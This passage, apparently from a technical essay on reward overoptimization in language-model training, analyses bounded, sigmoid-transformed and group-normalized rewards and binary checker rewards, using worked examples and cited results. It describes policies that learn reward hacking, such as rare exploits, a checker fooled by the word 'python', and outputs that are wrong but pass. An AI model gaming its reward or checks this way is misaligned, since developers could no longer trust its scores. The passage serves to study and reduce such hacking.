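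Theorem 2 limits how much a light-tailed true value can rise at a given divergence, even without a penalty. Developers who drop the penalty can still measure the divergence, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet do to track how far their policy has drifted. If the proxy score has risen by more than the limit on true value, some of the increase must be error.

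## Bounded, clipped and rescaled rewards

Developers can keep the KL penalty and limit the reward instead of switching to a chi-squared or Rényi penalty. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty, but how much true value it preserves depends on where the bound is set.

### A ceiling on each score

If all scores lie within a range of width R, the Donsker–Varadhan bound implies that no policy can raise the average score by more than R·√(KL/2). With scores between 0 and 10, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats allows a rise of at most 0.12, compared with 15 in the unbounded Pareto example.

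In the running example, V is standard normal and the independent error has tail x^-3. If every score above a ceiling C is replaced with C, then as β falls toward zero, the best policy puts all its probability on outputs that reach the ceiling. These outputs have equal rewards, so they keep their relative frequencies from the base policy, and full optimization is the same as threshold selection at C.

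| Ceiling | Share of base outputs that reach it | Divergence at full optimization | Average V at full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 8% | 2.5 nats | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.03 |

A ceiling of 100 makes the reward bounded, but optimizing it yields almost no true gain. The ceiling of 3.1 is close to the best one in this example. A low ceiling is also easier to check. If 8% of base outputs reach it, a sample of 1,000 contains about 80 of them, and people can judge those to estimate the average V under full optimization.

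The ceiling reduces the achievable gain in V if the error is light-tailed. With a standard normal error, a ceiling that 8% of outputs reach also gives an average V of 1.3 at full optimization. Without the ceiling, the average V would be 3.2 at 10 nats and would keep rising.

### Sigmoid and log-sigmoid transforms

A smooth transform flattens high scores gradually. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that people prefer the first of two responses with probability σ(r₁ - r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) is the sigmoid function. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses σ(r - r_ref) as the reward, where r is the new response's score and r_ref is the score of a reference response. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to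 the reference.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use the logarithm of the same probability. They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference, and they aim for a policy that reweights the base policy by P(good)^(1/β). Exponential tilting gives this policy if the reward is log P(good), which is log σ(r - r_ref). The transformed reward is roughly linear well below the reference and levels off above it.

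Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, using the raw scores would multiply the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, while using the log-sigmoid would multiply it by only 1.01.

The effect on rare exploits can be much larger. Suppose ordinary answers score the same as the reference, and an exploit scores 16 points more but has a base probability of one in a million. With raw scores and β = 1, the best policy uses the exploit 90% of the time. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at the reference, so a developer who wants the same pressure on small differences would lower β to 0.25. With the sigmoid and this lower β, the best policy uses the exploit about once in 135,000 outputs.

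The reference has to be chosen for each prompt, because training on comparisons determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set it at the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores. The log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 performed worse than the raw reward.

Neither transform creates ties, so very strong optimization still favors the highest scores. Far above the reference, both fall short of their maximum by about e^(-(r - r_ref)). At small β, this makes them act like a soft threshold about log(1/β) points above the reference. In the running example with a sigmoid and a reference of 0, the average V peaks at a little over 1 when β is around 0.02, and falls to about 0.3 at β = 0.00005. The true gain disappears slowly as β approaches 0, because dividing β by 1,000 raises the threshold by only 7 points.

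### Bounding each score or the average

These methods bound each score before averaging. Bounding the average instead, as in σ(E[U]) minus a KL penalty, leaves a light-tailed V near its base level when scores are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues argue. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign.)

In the Pareto example, the base policy has an average score of 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs has an average of about 16.5, which puts σ(E[U]) within a ten-millionth of its maximum, and its divergence from the base policy is only 0.15 nats. After that, it can gain almost nothing except by reducing its divergence. If the developer instead applies the sigmoid to each score before averaging, the same 1% of outputs can raise the average reward by at most 0.01.

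### Selection by rank

Best-of-n sampling and threshold selection use only the order of the scores, so strictly increasing transforms such as the sigmoid and log-sigmoid do not change which outputs are selected, provided that the threshold is set to select the same share of outputs. In the running example, the best of a million draws has an average V of 0.04 with or without a sigmoid.

Clipping can help because it creates ties. If the developer clips scores at 3.1 and breaks ties at random, the best of a million draws is a random output from the top 8%, with an average V of 1.3.

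A transform can also change how responses rank when developers sum several rewards. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the helpfulness reference and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time each, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time, respectively. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but after the log-sigmoid the first, more balanced response has the higher total. This changes which response best-of-n sampling selects, because of the trade-off between goals rather than the tail of either score.

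### Results from training

Fu and colleagues compared several reward transforms while training Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that also trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. After each model had trained for one pass through the data, another language model compared its answers to the starting model's, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
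|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The clipped reward probably fails because its range moves. The ceiling rises with the policy's scores, so training can keep pushing them upward. In the same study, fixed ceilings and a stronger KL penalty each reduced reward hacking. During a second pass of training, the win rate fell with minimum–maximum rescaling but stayed high with the sigmoid.

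The weak result for the log-sigmoid contrasts with the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which it beat the raw reward at every level of KL divergence and reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists. The log-sigmoid also has a ceiling, so a ceiling alone can't explain the sigmoid's success.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to its effect on the critic, which has difficulty learning to predict very large rewards. The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% during GRPO training on the raw reward. With the sigmoid it also fell, but less, and ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. The sigmoid also did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which gave developers more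 time to stop training.

Overoptimization doesn't require large scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs, where the proxy and true reward both range from 0 to 1. As optimization gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40. Selecting the output with the highest proxy score from many draws eventually brings the true reward close to 0.10, because the proxy overrates some rare, bad outputs.

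Clipping also can't remove a bias that operates within the allowed range. In *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of preferences for following instructions and for hedging words such as "possibly". Clipping extreme scores worked well when 10% of the training pairs rewarded hedging, but was "disastrous", in their words, when 20% did.

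Their own method treats small differences in score as noise. It scores each response several times with parts of the reward model randomly switched off, groups responses whose scores are not reliably different, and uses each group's rank as the reward. Policies trained on these ranks did better than those trained on raw rewards by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties. In one of those 14, the policy trained on ranks averaged 33.4% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 51.6% for the raw reward, but a failed run made the results highly variable. All these policies were trained with GRPO, which already limits extreme rewards, so the improvement is evidence for ignoring small differences rather than for bounding large ones.

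### Normalization within a group

GRPO limits outliers without a fixed ceiling, because it measures each reward in standard deviations from its group's average. In a group of 8, no reward can be more than √7, or about 2.65, standard deviations above the average. If one reward is d above the average, the deviations of the other seven add up to -d, so their squares add up to at least d²/7. The variance is therefore at least (d² + d²/7)/8 = d²/7, and the standard deviation is at least d/√7.

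In a group of eight outputs where seven score 0, the eighth has a normalized reward of 2.65 whether it scores 1 or 1,000,000. (Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 when calculating the variance gives 2.47.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, normalization preserves only which reward is higher.

Normalizing rewards within a group can make trivial differences count as much as large ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) rewards recommended items by the share of people who named them. If only one output in a group names an item that anyone chose, that output gets the same normalized reward whether one person in 40 chose the item or all 40 did. In one run without length control, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47.

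The protection also weakens as groups grow, because the largest possible normalized reward in a group of n outputs is √(n - 1), or about 32 for a group of 1,000. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that in very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the update without changing its direction. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) cautions that limiting normalized rewards doesn't limit the total change to the model when training makes several passes over the same outputs.

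For a rare exploit in small groups, its size therefore matters much less than how often it appears.

### Rewards for passing a check

For mathematics and programming, developers often use a reward of 1 if an output passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that as β falls to zero, the best policy becomes the base policy restricted to outputs that pass. In that limit, the best policy's accuracy is the share of the base policy's passing outputs that are correct.

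Suppose 20% of the base policy's outputs are right and pass the checker, and another 1% are wrong but pass. Full optimization gives 20/21, or 95%, right answers. On a harder problem where only 0.1% of outputs are right and 1% are still wrong but pass, it gives 0.1/1.1, or 9%. That is 91 times the base rate, but the other 91% of the optimized policy's outputs are wrong answers that exploit the checker. Reaching 95% on the harder problem would require that at most about one in 19,000 base outputs be wrong but pass.

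No error in this example is larger than 1, so the result depends on how common false passes are compared with real successes. The same imbalance appears in the groups sampled during training. On the harder problem, a group of 8 outputs from the base model has a 7.7% chance of including a false pass and a 0.8% chance of including a right answer. About 92% of groups contain no passing output and provide no training signal for GRPO.

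These percentages describe the ideal policy. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always repeats one passing output gets the same reward as one that produces all of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that real models trained with a very small β tend to collapse onto a few passing outputs. The share of right answers could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which outputs those are.

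The calculation also assumes that a wrong answer that passes once will always pass. If a wrong answer instead has a 1% chance of passing each time it is checked, a right answer has an average reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.01, so full optimization gives only right answers, even on the harder problem. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model of GRPO that accuracy rises toward 100% whenever right answers pass more often than wrong ones, and falls toward zero when they pass less often. In the paper's programming experiments, accuracy switched between rising and falling at the predicted point.

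Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found the same distinction. Random errors mostly slowed learning, although they also lowered final accuracy in some runs of limited length. Errors that a policy could learn to trigger often caused a plateau or collapse. In one experiment, by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Naturally occurring errors can also be harmless. Incomplete tests in one programming dataset inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems didn't fall, and false passes didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

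### When true value has a heavy tail

The argument for capping rewards depends on very high scores being mostly error. Kwa and colleagues give stock trading as a counterexample. The developer wants profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed, so training an agent on clipped profits gives it no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Suppose one trading strategy earns 0.5 every day, and another earns 2 on 99% of days but loses 1,000 on the rest, for an average loss of about 8 a day. If the developer clips each day's profit to between -1 and 1, the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.98, so the losing strategy looks better. The original reward had no error, but on days when the second strategy loses 1,000, the clipped reward is too high by 999. If losses are heavy-tailed, so is this error, and it is largest on the worst days.

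Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip changes in score to [-1, 1]. A move worth 1,000 points then counts the same as a move worth 1, so the agent learns to score often rather than to make high-scoring moves. Kwa and colleagues cite this as a case where changing the reward can be harmless because the game's score wasn't exactly what the researchers wanted.

When a chatbot answers ordinary questions, probably no answer is thousands of times as valuable as a good one. A score that high is more likely to be an error, so a ceiling on the reward should do little harm. A floor is riskier, because a dangerous answer could be thousands of times worse than an unhelpful one. *LongR* (2026) found that a floor of -1 on its reward raised accuracy on questions about long documents from 36.2% to 37.0%, but that test didn't measure rare harms.
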